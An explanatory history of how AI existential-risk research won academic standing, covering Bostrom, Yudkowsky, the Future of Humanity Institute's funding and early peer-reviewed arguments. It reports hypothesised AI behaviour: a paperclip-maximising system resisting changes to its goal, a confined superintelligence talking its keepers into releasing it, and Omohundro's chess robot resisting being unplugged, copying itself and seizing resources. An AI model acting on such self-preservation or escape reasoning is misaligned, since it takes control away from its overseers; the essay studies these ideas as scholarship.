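# How existential risk from AI became an academic subject at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley

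## What were the ideas before universities took them up, and what counts as academic standing?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI will kill everyone, or leave people alive with most of humanity's future permanently lost. Around 2000 the people who worried about this wrote mainly for one another, on email lists and the websites of small nonprofits. By 2016 Oxford, Cambridge and the University of California, Berkeley each had a centre that studied it. Oxford closed its centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, in 2024.

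### Existential risk, superintelligence and alignment

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom arrived at this definition by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is a personal loss that the owner can recover from. Genocide can destroy a whole people, but it is local. The thinning of the ozone layer affects everybody, but humanity can survive it. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Because the definition includes lost potential, it also covers outcomes short of extinction, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres,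 2024), a history of existential risk studies, treats this concern with lost potential as a break with earlier work and dates the field from Bostrom's paper.

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They achieve things no individual could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and they do worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

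AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In an early illustration from Bostrom's 2002 paper, someone tells a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It follows the instruction literally, converting all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and killing the person who asked. Writers at the time called the remedy "Friendly AI". The word "alignment" came over a decade later, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that took up the problem in the early 2000s.

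### From Good's paper to the mailing lists

Beard and Torres trace the idea of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler. Alan Turing raised the subject in 1951, in a passage that Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). Turing thought that even if people could keep the machines subservient by cutting their power at the right moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

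I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, turned the worry into an argument in 1965. If a machine could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, he reasoned, it could also design a machine better than itself, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. That machine could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. The argument works only if each improvement makes the next one feasible, which Good took more or less for granted. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control, but he did not work out what would happen if it were not.

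Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He expected the technology to build one within thirty years and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." His term for this break, the Singularity, remained in use.

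The readers who took Vinge most seriously were transhumanists, people who think humanity should use technology to go beyond its biological limits. Many of them met through the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in California in 1992, and an email list that the extropians had started a year earlier. This account comes from *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, a history from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank close to the movement. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) names some of the more thoughtful regulars of the 1990s, among them the economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, who later worked at Oxford's institute. Bostrom, an insider himself, admits that the quality of postings varied, "putting it mildly", but thinks the best discussions were well ahead of anything in books or journals.

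Subscribers to the list already discussed extinction, though often in connection with nanotechnology, the hoped-for engineering of matter atom by atom. In a post titled *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, one subscriber asked whether a person could be an extropian and still believe that only a worldwide dictatorship was likely to stop a nanotechnological disaster from ending all life. The question was pointed because subscribers tended to be libertarian.

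### The Singularity Institute and LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI then about 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. The institute's tax forms said its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Over the next three years, Yudkowsky came to think that intelligence would not bring good values with it and that somebody would have to work out how to build them in. The institute moved most of its research to that problem.

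Yudkowsky published on the web, without journal review, in documents numbered like software versions. *Coding a Transhuman AI* 2.2.0 appeared in September 2000 and *Friendly AI* 0.9 the year after. The Singularity Institute, which was founded to hasten superintelligence, became MIRI in 2013 and spent the following years on the mathematical foundations of alignment. It has since given up hope that anyone will solve the alignment problem in time, and now campaigns to stop AI development until someone solves it.

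LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, grew out of Yudkowsky's frustration with the members of SL4, a transhumanist mailing list he had been running. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he decided to teach people to reason well first, so that some of them could then do AI safety research. He began posting these lessons in 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson, and in 2009 they became the initial material for LessWrong. At its peak, the forum drew over 15,000 page views a day. Activity then fell so far that some users declared the site dead, before a new team took over in 2017, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*. Many alignment researchers now gather there, and some post their findings on it before, or instead of, sending them to a journal.

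### Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003

Bostrom belonged to the same circles and also had a career in philosophy. In 1998 he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to develop a form of transhumanism that was "academically respectable" and free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in the earlier groups. So people inside the movement began seeking academic standing well before any university had a centre.

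*Existential Risks* began as a talk in Palo Alto in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology. Bostrom then posted an expanded draft online and asked for comments (Foresight Institute, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*). In the published version, he thanks the philosophers John Leslie and Peter Singer, as well as Hanson and Brian Atkins. Little of the paper is about AI. Bostrom ranks sudden disasters roughly by probability, and "badly programmed superintelligence" comes fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down.

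Bostrom's references show how little academic literature there was to build on. He cited seven works on superintelligence. Two were books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, one published by Harvard's university press and the other by Oxford's. The others included Vinge's essay, a trade book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and pieces in *Extropy Online* and the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Bostrom referred readers to Yudkowsky's website for further analysis of how a machine's goals might go wrong.

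The 2003 paper sets out the argument more fully. Bostrom argued that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a superintelligence could have any goal, even one as arbitrary as making as many paperclips as possible. It would also resist attempts to change that goal. A machine built to make paperclips, for example, would reject a new goal because adopting it would lead to fewer paperclips. It might therefore turn first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom took some comfort from the same reasoning, because a machine that began with friendly goals would want to keep them. The argument assumes a system with a definite, explicit top goal. Bostrom conceded that humans may not have one, but he recommended building superintelligence with one. He later developed parts of the argument into the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses.

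Bostrom gives little support for one step in his argument, that a superintelligence confined to a text-only computer might talk its keepers into releasing it. The "preliminary experimental evidence" he mentions is a web page by Yudkowsky.

Bostrom's paper, the leading academic statement of the danger in 2003, recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", which may seem odd to readers who know the later debate. He expected somebody to build it eventually anyway, and he also feared nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both dangers in turn, but if a friendly superintelligence came first, it could deal with nanotechnology on humanity's behalf.

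### Why it looked like science fiction

Outsiders had reasons to treat these ideas as science fiction. They already knew the plot from HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001*, and Good himself had found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside the genre. Bostrom's 2003 paper also lists the revival of frozen bodies among the things a superintelligence might bring. As late as 2013, an essay in *The Kenyon Review* compared the Singularity to a science fiction novel, valuable perhaps only for the anxieties and hopes it betrays, and "masked, in this case, as nonfiction". Physicists who warned of nuclear extinction could point to the bombs, but no superintelligence existed, so readers had only the reasoning and whatever they could learn about the person offering it. Academic credentials help readers judge that person. A reader can infer from a university post that other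 scholars have judged the author competent. Review means that somebody besides the author has looked for mistakes, and an academic press puts its own name on the book. These credentials don't test the prediction, but they give a busy person some reason to read on.

### Three kinds of academic standing

Whether a subject is respectable is a separate question from whether its central argument is right. "Academic standing" can mean three things, and a subject may have some of them without the others.

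Work has institutional standing when a university employs the people who do it or gives them a centre. Bostrom's 2003 paper has this standing, since it gives his address as Oxford's philosophy faculty, which became home to the Future of Humanity Institute two years later. Such an address is weak evidence of what colleagues think of a particular claim. Bostrom had published in *Mind* and *Synthese*, both established philosophy journals, on the doomsday argument, a puzzle about what probability theory implies for human survival. A philosophy faculty could value that work without having an opinion about superintelligence.

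Editorial standing means that a journal or press has accepted the work after review. Oxford's online archive lists Bostrom's *Existential risks* as peer reviewed, and Bostrom thanks several anonymous referees in the paper. But it appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the new name of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which the World Transhumanist Association had started. The archive gives the publisher as IEET. Bostrom had co-founded the association, so he was publishing in its own journal. The referees may have been strict, but a sceptical outsider would give their approval less weight than that of referees at a journal with no stake in the subject.

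Expert standing means that specialists outside the founding circle treat the matter as a serious question, whether or not they agree on the answer. Beard and Torres illustrate how an idea can gain this standing with the hypothesis that an asteroid impact wiped out the dinosaurs, which Luis and Walter Alvarez published in 1980. Most geologists then doubted that global catastrophes happened at all, and many attributed the apparent mass extinctions to gaps in the fossil record. The hypothesis had editorial standing from the start, but it gained wide acceptance only after 1990, when the identification of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico persuaded scientists that such catastrophes had occurred.

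For years, AI risk had institutional standing but very little standing among experts. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, and the wider group of researchers worried about extinction, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares the suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". These are two people's impressions, not measurements, and the main funder of the publication also pays for much AI safety research. Still, the period they describe includes years when Bostrom had an institute at Oxford and Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, had a centre at Berkeley. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in academia. Transformer links the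 change to the spread of the idea that AI will transform society, which leaves open how much the university centres contributed.

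## How did the Future of Humanity Institute win a place at Oxford?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began in 2005, when a technology entrepreneur gave Oxford a very large sum to study the future. Nick Bostrom, who already worked at the university, won a small share of it for the questions that interested him. AI played little part in the institute's founding, and its early work was mostly on the ethics of human enhancement. It turned seriously to AI only around 2011, when it already had a publication record and a settled place in the university.

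The fullest account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), a researcher who joined in January 2006 and stayed until the institute closed. He warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. The Future of Humanity Institute (2024) published it, and Oxford's online archive marks it "Reviewed (other)", a vaguer label than the "peer reviewed" it gives Bostrom's 2002 paper. The journalist Tom Ough was an outsider, but his *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* relies heavily on former FHI staff, including Sandberg, because the university answered his detailed questions with a statement it had already issued. Readers can check what both accounts say about money, at least, against what the funders published.

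### James Martin's gift

James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology, had studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and thought that university researchers had become too specialised. In June 2005 he gave the university £60 million for an interdisciplinary research school, according to Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005), though Ough puts the gift at over £70 million. Martin wanted scholars to have time for problems that "could threaten the future of humanity itself", in a remark quoted by the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank. The new school, now the Oxford Martin School, had a small central staff and a changeable set of research institutes, which included FHI.

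Bostrom was then finishing a two-year research fellowship in Oxford's philosophy faculty. He heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who shared his interest in human enhancement, and took his case to the university's fundraising office. Former staff tell a story that the university seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donor dinner and Martin was "blown away". Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, could find only second-hand versions of it. Martin died in 2013. Bostrom can't remember which dinner happened when, but says there was no single turning point.

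Sandberg points out that academic funders prefer research that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI had none of these. Martin could ignore these criteria. He already believed that this century would determine humanity's fate, so his support is poor evidence that scholars took existential risk seriously. But his money paid a few people to work on the subject at Oxford for three years, during which they could apply for grants and publish like other academics.

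### Shelter inside the university

Two parts of Oxford protected the institute. Within the Martin School, other institutes studied specific topics, and FHI's job was to look out for long-term issues that cut across them. Martin took a special interest in its research and argued for it on his visits. The school's director, Ian Goldin, pressed researchers to explain how their findings could change anything in practice, and the school would help them take those findings to governments.

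The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) shared offices in Littlegate House with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which opened at Oxford in 2003. The two suited each other because the centre's philosophers understood practical ethics broadly enough to include global policy and the interests of future generations. A subject that broad could also include human extinction, so FHI's researchers could present their work as a branch of ethics that their neighbours already practised.

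The philosophy faculty also had a say in whom FHI hired. In July 2005 its staff interviewed Sandberg, who had a doctorate in computational neuroscience. He explained some neuroscience to them and mentioned that he could build websites. Like Bostrom, he was a veteran of the extropian mailing list. Bostrom could therefore recruit from his own circle, but only people a panel of ordinary academics would accept. Sandberg recalls that this ruled out some candidates, because outsiders on the panels wanted to see work they could understand.

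Unusually for a university, FHI did not require its researchers to teach, and the pressure to publish in the usual journals fell over time. Bostrom wanted to spare them as many distractions as he could, so he held very few planning meetings. In return, they accepted contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that Oxford finds it almost impossible to dismiss anybody, so short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual people and part with those who did not work out. He guesses that about 30% of them received an offer to stay. The arrangement gave Bostrom great freedom over what the institute studied but left most of the staff without the permanent posts that normally show a university's commitment to a field.

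### Papers that other academics would recognise

FHI's first big project was ENHANCE, which studied the ethics and social effects of human enhancement from 2006 to 2008 with European Union funding. FHI and the Uehiro Centre took the part on cognitive enhancement, the improvement of abilities such as memory and attention. Sandberg says the staff produced what the grant required and used the protection it gave them to pursue the questions they cared about most.

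The work was still respectable applied ethics. In 2006, Bostrom and Toby Ord, a philosopher who later joined FHI, published a paper on status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are just because they are that way. As a test for this bias, they proposed asking anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence whether it would be good to lower it. A person who rejects both changes owes an explanation of why the present level is the best one. An ethicist could find this test useful without holding any view about superintelligence.

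From November 2005 to July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, with 32 more in preparation, as well as 43 other articles and book chapters and five books. Sandberg takes these figures from the institute's own report on its achievements. This output is remarkable for a director and three salaried researchers, though associates presumably wrote part of it. The work also covered a wide range of subjects. In August 2007, for example, Guy Kahane, whom Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists among FHI's people, published a co-edited volume of essays on Wittgenstein.

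Sandberg concedes that FHI did a fair amount of this research to satisfy grants. Staff "felt strongly constrained to produce papers that were academically legible", he writes, meaning papers that other academics would recognise as belonging to their field. He also quotes a colleague whom LessWrong readers asked in 2011 why FHI's output was so scattered. The colleague replied that private donors did not give enough, so the institute had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work in return. By that year FHI's most-cited article was Bostrom and Sandberg's piece on cognitive enhancement in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. FHI's early publications therefore show that its researchers could satisfy referees, mostly on subjects other than AI.

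### The insurer and the income

The link with Amlin, a London insurer, took FHI even further from its main interests. Bostrom advised the company in 2010. According to the University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a summary of Bostrom's influence outside academia, this advice impressed Amlin so much that it put £900,000 into a joint project. Sandberg gives the same sum and believes Amlin was the first company to collaborate with Oxford's philosophers.

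Amlin's problem was that insurers rely on the same few mathematical models to estimate losses from catastrophes. If one is wrong, many companies will make the same mistake at once, much as banks did before the financial crisis of 2007–8. FHI's team studied how people in insurance come to trust such models, and in 2015 it produced a scoring system for the risk. Sandberg thought the research useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to another group at Oxford. The collaboration began in 2013, although Ough places it in the institute's early days. Amlin found FHI's researchers worth paying for help with a practical problem, but its funding is not evidence of what anyone thought of AI risk.

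According to Sandberg, 60% of FHI's income between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The sums he lists total a little over £4 million, including about £2.5 million from the Martin School. They leave out the European money for ENHANCE and two large grants that FHI won in 2015. A later donor examined the accounts in early 2017 and found that most of the institute's funding came from academic grants, a category missing from Sandberg's split. Though incomplete, his percentages are a fair guide to who kept FHI going in its first decade, when one benefactor's school paid for most of it.

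### The turn to AI, 2009 to 2012

FHI's members had talked about the danger from AI for years without making it central to their research. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became its own book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Colleagues met to discuss the drafts, and some of those discussions led to separate papers. Meanwhile, the enhancement work was ending. Academics and the public were still interested in it, but FHI's staff had come to think it would matter much less in the coming years than AI or global catastrophes.

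The Martin School again paid for the change. In 2011 it started a Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, with Bostrom as director, and gave it £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. The programme's brief was to study long-range technological change and its possible effects on society, which was broad enough to include superintelligence without mentioning it. Its most famous result was Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that automation might put 47% of jobs at risk, a figure that Sandberg says many people have misunderstood.

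The first technical researchers on AI safety arrived in the same period. Stuart Armstrong joined in September 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, and they worked on how to design an advanced system that stays under control. FHI, by then more than six years old, also began to hold conferences on AI, where its staff met people who built the technology. Oxford had accepted a general institute for the study of the future, and Bostrom used that freedom to move it towards AI, so the university had not had to decide whether AI risk deserved its own centre.

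### Who paid after 2014

FHI's income rose steeply after *Superintelligence* came out. In July 2015 its researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies. Of this, $1.5 million went to a new centre on AI strategy under Bostrom, and the rest went to a project by Owain Evans on how a machine could infer what people value. This was the first large sum FHI had received specifically for AI safety, but it came from a funder that already believed in the cause and had hosted Bostrom as a speaker at its conference in Puerto Rico that January.

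A grant announced the following month is better evidence of academic standing. The European Research Council gave Bostrom €2 million under its scheme for established researchers. The council's reviewers had no particular reason to favour FHI, and they had to choose among proposals from many established fields. In the latest round the council funded 9.6% of 3,329 proposals, according to the University of Oxford's *Fourteen Oxford academics awarded major European Research Council Advanced Grants* (2026), though the rate in Bostrom's year may have been different.

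Those reviewers approved a proposal from Bostrom that was broader than AI safety and existential risk, the purposes Timelines Wiki gives for the grant. Its subject was the precautionary principle, the rule that when a technology might do catastrophic harm, people should hold back until scientists have settled the uncertainty. According to the project's entry on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research, Bostrom saw two faults in the rule. Sometimes the research that would settle the uncertainty is dangerous, as when virologists make a pathogen more infectious to study it. And many decisions depend less on the science than on moral questions that no experiment can settle, such as how much the living owe to future generations.

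Bostrom proposed to build a replacement in three steps. The team would first work out how to decide when people are unsure which moral view is right, partly by borrowing from voting theory. It would then add methods for dealing with ignorance of the facts. One source of such ignorance is what FHI's researchers called the anthropic shadow. Nobody is alive to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the historical record makes such events look rarer than they are. Finally, the team would test the resulting principles on geoengineering, biotechnology that could be used as a weapon, and "automation and machine intelligence", the three cases listed in the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015).

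So the council's reviewers accepted Bostrom as a serious philosopher of risk and advanced AI as a reasonable example to study. They did not have to agree that superintelligence was likely, or that it would be dangerous. The money did eventually help the AI work. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* lists two relevant results. One is a long report by Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for promoting nanotechnology, which offered a different interpretation of how AI's capabilities could develop. The other is Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world", in which he argues that some future level of technology might devastate civilisation unless countries learn to coordinate far better.

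Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) then became FHI's most important funder. The foundation was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. In March 2017 it gave FHI £1.6 million, most of which went into reserves. FHI was spending about £1 million a year and had only £327,000 in unrestricted funds, so it could not promise people jobs until it knew whether the next academic grant would arrive. In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) called *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far and praised FHI's researchers for their breadth, their philosophical sophistication and "values aligned with effective altruism".

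A research council would not normally count shared values in an applicant's favour. The foundation and FHI were close in other ways too. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for the foundation, had been a research fellow at FHI until November 2014, according to Timelines Wiki, and FHI's staff reviewed the foundation's explanation before it appeared. Although they admired FHI, Beckstead and his colleagues thought that much of its most important work came from Bostrom alone, so that extra money might achieve less and less, and that junior researchers got too little guidance. Almost three years after *Superintelligence*, they also thought FHI's technical skill in machine learning was "somewhat limited", which might make it less credible on the subject and cause it to miss important points. Being at Oxford had evidently not given FHI the expertise that AI researchers would look for, although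 it had begun to hire people who had it.

The second grant was much larger. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called it the largest donation in the history of the philosophy faculty. Only £6 million came up front, and the rest, up to the full £13.3 million, depended on FHI finding people to hire. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* puts the maximum at £13.4 million over three years, for work on AI, biosecurity and broad questions of strategy. A large part of the money remained unspent, which Sandberg blames on the faculty's limited capacity to process new appointments and on later freezes. The size of the gift made FHI important to the faculty's finances, but it gave the philosophers no new evidence about the quality of the research, since the donor had reached its own view long before.

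### Forty staff and a doubtful faculty

The new money let FHI grow quickly. In 2017 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, came to set up a programme on AI governance, which became the institute's largest team. A second team worked on biological threats. In 2018 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, started a scheme that paid young researchers to spend two years at the institute, and FHI began to fund doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. At its peak, just before the pandemic, it had around 40 staff, as well as interns and visitors. Sandberg remembers desks in every corner and research meetings where people had to stand.

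How the rest of Oxford regarded all this is harder to establish. The best documentary evidence in FHI's favour is the summary of Bostrom's influence that mentions Amlin. Oxford's philosophers submitted it to the 2014 round of the national assessment that helps decide how much public money British universities receive. They chose the work on existential risk when they had every reason to pick work that would score well. As evidence of its quality, they cited the journals and presses that had published it and a prize that *Risk Analysis* had given the paper on the anthropic shadow.

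The submission is advocacy, however, and it had to show influence outside academia, which is different from earning the respect of other philosophers. It is based on five publications, none mainly about AI. One, from *Nature*, estimates how often a physical accident could destroy a planet, allowing for the fact that observers can only live where no such accident has happened. The description of the research mentions AI just once, in a list of the threats covered by a 2008 collection of essays. The philosophy faculty was therefore vouching for research on catastrophic risk in general when it put FHI's work forward for national assessment.

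Some philosophers seem to have been less impressed in private. An academic from another department told Ough that those in the faculty "didn't have much regard for" FHI. This is weak evidence, because it is one person's impression of other people's opinions and the faculty's chair chose not to comment. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, gave Ough a more specific explanation. He said the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals that other scholars cite, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

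That difference had mattered less in the early years, when FHI needed academic grants and its staff wrote accordingly. Once a sympathetic foundation provided most of the institute's funding, they had less reason to write for the faculty's approval. By then non-philosophers far outnumbered philosophers at FHI, but it still had to hire through a philosophy faculty, and Sandberg says that senior appointments from other fields were nearly impossible. Bostrom, by all accounts, spent little time on relations with the faculty. Sandberg counts this among FHI's failures and says its members "did not invest enough in university politics" to keep a stable place there.

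## Where did arguments about AI catastrophe first pass peer review?

The case that AI might destroy humanity reached a major academic press in 2008, when Oxford University Press published a chapter on it by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom's 2002 paper had already passed peer review, but at a journal that transhumanists ran. Over the six years after 2008, the argument appeared in conference proceedings, philosophy journals and special issues, though not at the conferences where machine-learning researchers publish. The reviewing varied widely. *Minds and Machines* sent Bostrom's most important paper to three anonymous referees, but it is unclear whether anyone refereed the workshop paper it built on.

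### A chapter in a book about catastrophes

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković 2008) collected essays on dangers such as pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, had planned the book in Oxford since 2004. They counted an event as a global catastrophe if it caused roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, as Baum (2009) explained in a *Risk Analysis* review. That threshold is far short of extinction, so an expert on influenza could contribute without having an opinion on whether AI would wipe out humanity. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote a foreword mostly about nuclear weapons, the environment and engineered pathogens. He asked readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" about superintelligent machines.

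The editors thank the physicist Cosma Shalizi for a close critical reading of the whole draft, but they mention no anonymous referees. However, the Future of Humanity Institute's page for *Global Catastrophic Risks* quotes *Nature* calling the book a "mine of peer-reviewed information". University presses usually take outside advice before they accept a book, so some review probably took place. It would have covered more than 500 pages, in which AI was one subject of many. Bostrom, who had been sending readers to Yudkowsky's website since 2002, chose him as an author.

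Yudkowsky wrote two chapters. One summarises well-established findings from psychologists' experiments on errors of judgement, so it needed little defence. The other is about AI, and its main addition to the older literature concerns I. J. Good's assumption that each improvement a machine makes to itself makes the next one feasible.

Yudkowsky compared this process to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago. Each fission in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. At 0.9994, it would have died out. If each improvement to an AI likewise triggers slightly more than one further improvement, a system that has been progressing slowly could suddenly leap ahead. The comparison doesn't show that the figure for AI is above one. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate it, but he still thought sharp jumps were likely.

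Such a jump might leave no time to correct mistakes, so he concluded that the first powerful AI must have safe goals from the start. It could kill people without being hostile, because they are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else". He also reported that AI researchers did not yet see this as part of their problem. His search of the technical literature had found little beyond short, unconnected papers. He named one exception, a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose last chapter mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and called for more research.

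Readers commented on the chapter before the publisher approved it. In June 2006 Yudkowsky sent both chapters to SL4, the extropians' list and several other mailing lists, and asked readers to report any "gross mistakes" (Yudkowsky 2006, *Two draft papers*). He called the AI chapter the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and wanted people to link to it instead of his earlier web document. By August he had thanked 13 people in the draft for their comments, including Robin Hanson, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and both editors.

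The opening sections of the printed chapter are shorter than in the August draft by Yudkowsky (2006) but make the same case in mostly the same words. The cuts include an anecdote about his father, a second round of argument about why monsters in pulp magazines carry off women, and an early statement that there were "no existing major works to cite", although the printed version says much the same towards the end. These are the kind of changes an editor makes. Many readers probably never saw the printed text, because the hardback cost £25 and Yudkowsky (2007) offered a draft free on his own site, under a licence that let anybody copy it.

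FHI held a conference on the book's subject in 2008. Sandberg considers the conference an important step in building an academic community. Yudkowsky spoke there, and AI was again one of several topics.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, presented *The Basic AI Drives* in Memphis in March 2008, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means machines with abilities as broad as a person's. Most AI researchers at the time worked on narrower tasks, and the organisers wanted to revive the field's original aim. Pei Wang, Ben Goertzel and Stan Franklin edited the proceedings for IOS Press.

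Anonymous reviewers helped choose the papers for the main conference. Omohundro spoke at a workshop held afterwards on the social and ethical implications of AGI. AGI-08 lists his paper among nine from the workshop, separately from the 32 full-length papers. The editors thanked 28 referees, three of whom had written workshop papers, but didn't say whether the referees had also read the workshop papers. The audience also overlapped with the mailing lists, since Goertzel, in *Announcement*, had advertised the conference on SL4 and hoped to see many of its members there.

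According to the transcript he later approved (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), Omohundro used his ten-minute slot to argue that even a robot built only to play chess would try to stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, much like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

His argument begins with self-improvement. A system that can rewrite its own program has a strong reason to do so, because a better program helps it in everything it does later. But an accidental change to its goals would spoil that later work, so the system also has a reason to be careful. It would therefore state its goals explicitly as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number according to how desirable it is.

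Omohundro relied on a theorem from economics that an agent can be exploited unless it acts as if it were maximising its expected utility. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one journey after another and end up where it started, with less money. Omohundro expected a self-examining AI to find and remove such faults before anybody exploited them. It would then maximise its utility consistently. If its goal were to play as many games of chess as possible, it would protect itself and gather resources so that it could play more.

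Omohundro admitted some exceptions. One came from Carl Shulman, a writer on AI risk who had read the paper informally and whose comments led Omohundro to extend it. An agent might gain by adopting a new goal of taking revenge on anyone who harms it, and letting its rivals see that it has done so, because they would then leave it alone. This was the only correction credited to a named person. Omohundro had posted the paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), on his own site three months before the conference, and he revised it in January 2008. At the talk he sent people to the site for the additions, which included Shulman's exception.

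Omohundro (2016) recalls in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that other listeners at his early lectures stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him. He had expected them to agree that there was a problem and start working on safe designs.

### Chalmers and the philosophers

David Chalmers, best known for his work on why physical processes in the brain give rise to experience, was the subject's first prominent champion in academic philosophy. He published a 59-page paper on the singularity in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (Chalmers 2010). He had thought about the idea since he was a student, but took it up again when asked to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, which Yudkowsky's institute ran. He remarked that most discussion since Good had taken place outside universities, on internet forums and in popular books.

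Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He distinguished AI at the human level from "AI+", which is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++", which is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His step from AI+ to AI++ assumes that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains shrink, the series may level off well short of AI++. Yudkowsky had used the reactor comparison to discuss the same weak point, but Chalmers made the assumption a separate premise, so a critic could reject it and still accept the rest of the argument.

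The journal then invited replies and published them in two special issues in 2012, guest-edited by Uziel Awret. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counts 26 contributions and notes that some engaged with his article in detail while others pursued ideas of their own. Hanson and Goertzel replied, as did people with no connection to the mailing lists, such as the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the AI researcher Drew McDermott. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's reply, "The Mystery of David Chalmers", begins by praising the article's clear style and organisation, according to an extract posted in Man Without Qualities' *Chalmers’ Singularity* (2012).

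A referee helps decide whether a paper is published, while someone invited to write a commentary may think the whole subject misguided and still be published. The two journal issues are therefore weak evidence that philosophers agreed with Chalmers, but they are better evidence than anything before them that experts took the idea seriously, because specialists with no stake in it spent time arguing about it.

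### The orthogonality thesis

Later writers usually cite the statement of the argument for AI catastrophe in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012). The paper appeared in May 2012 in *Minds and Machines*, a journal read mainly by philosophers of AI and of cognitive science. It was part of a special issue on the philosophy and theory of AI, whose guest editor, the philosopher Vincent Müller, also joined FHI. Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees, several colleagues at FHI, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute.

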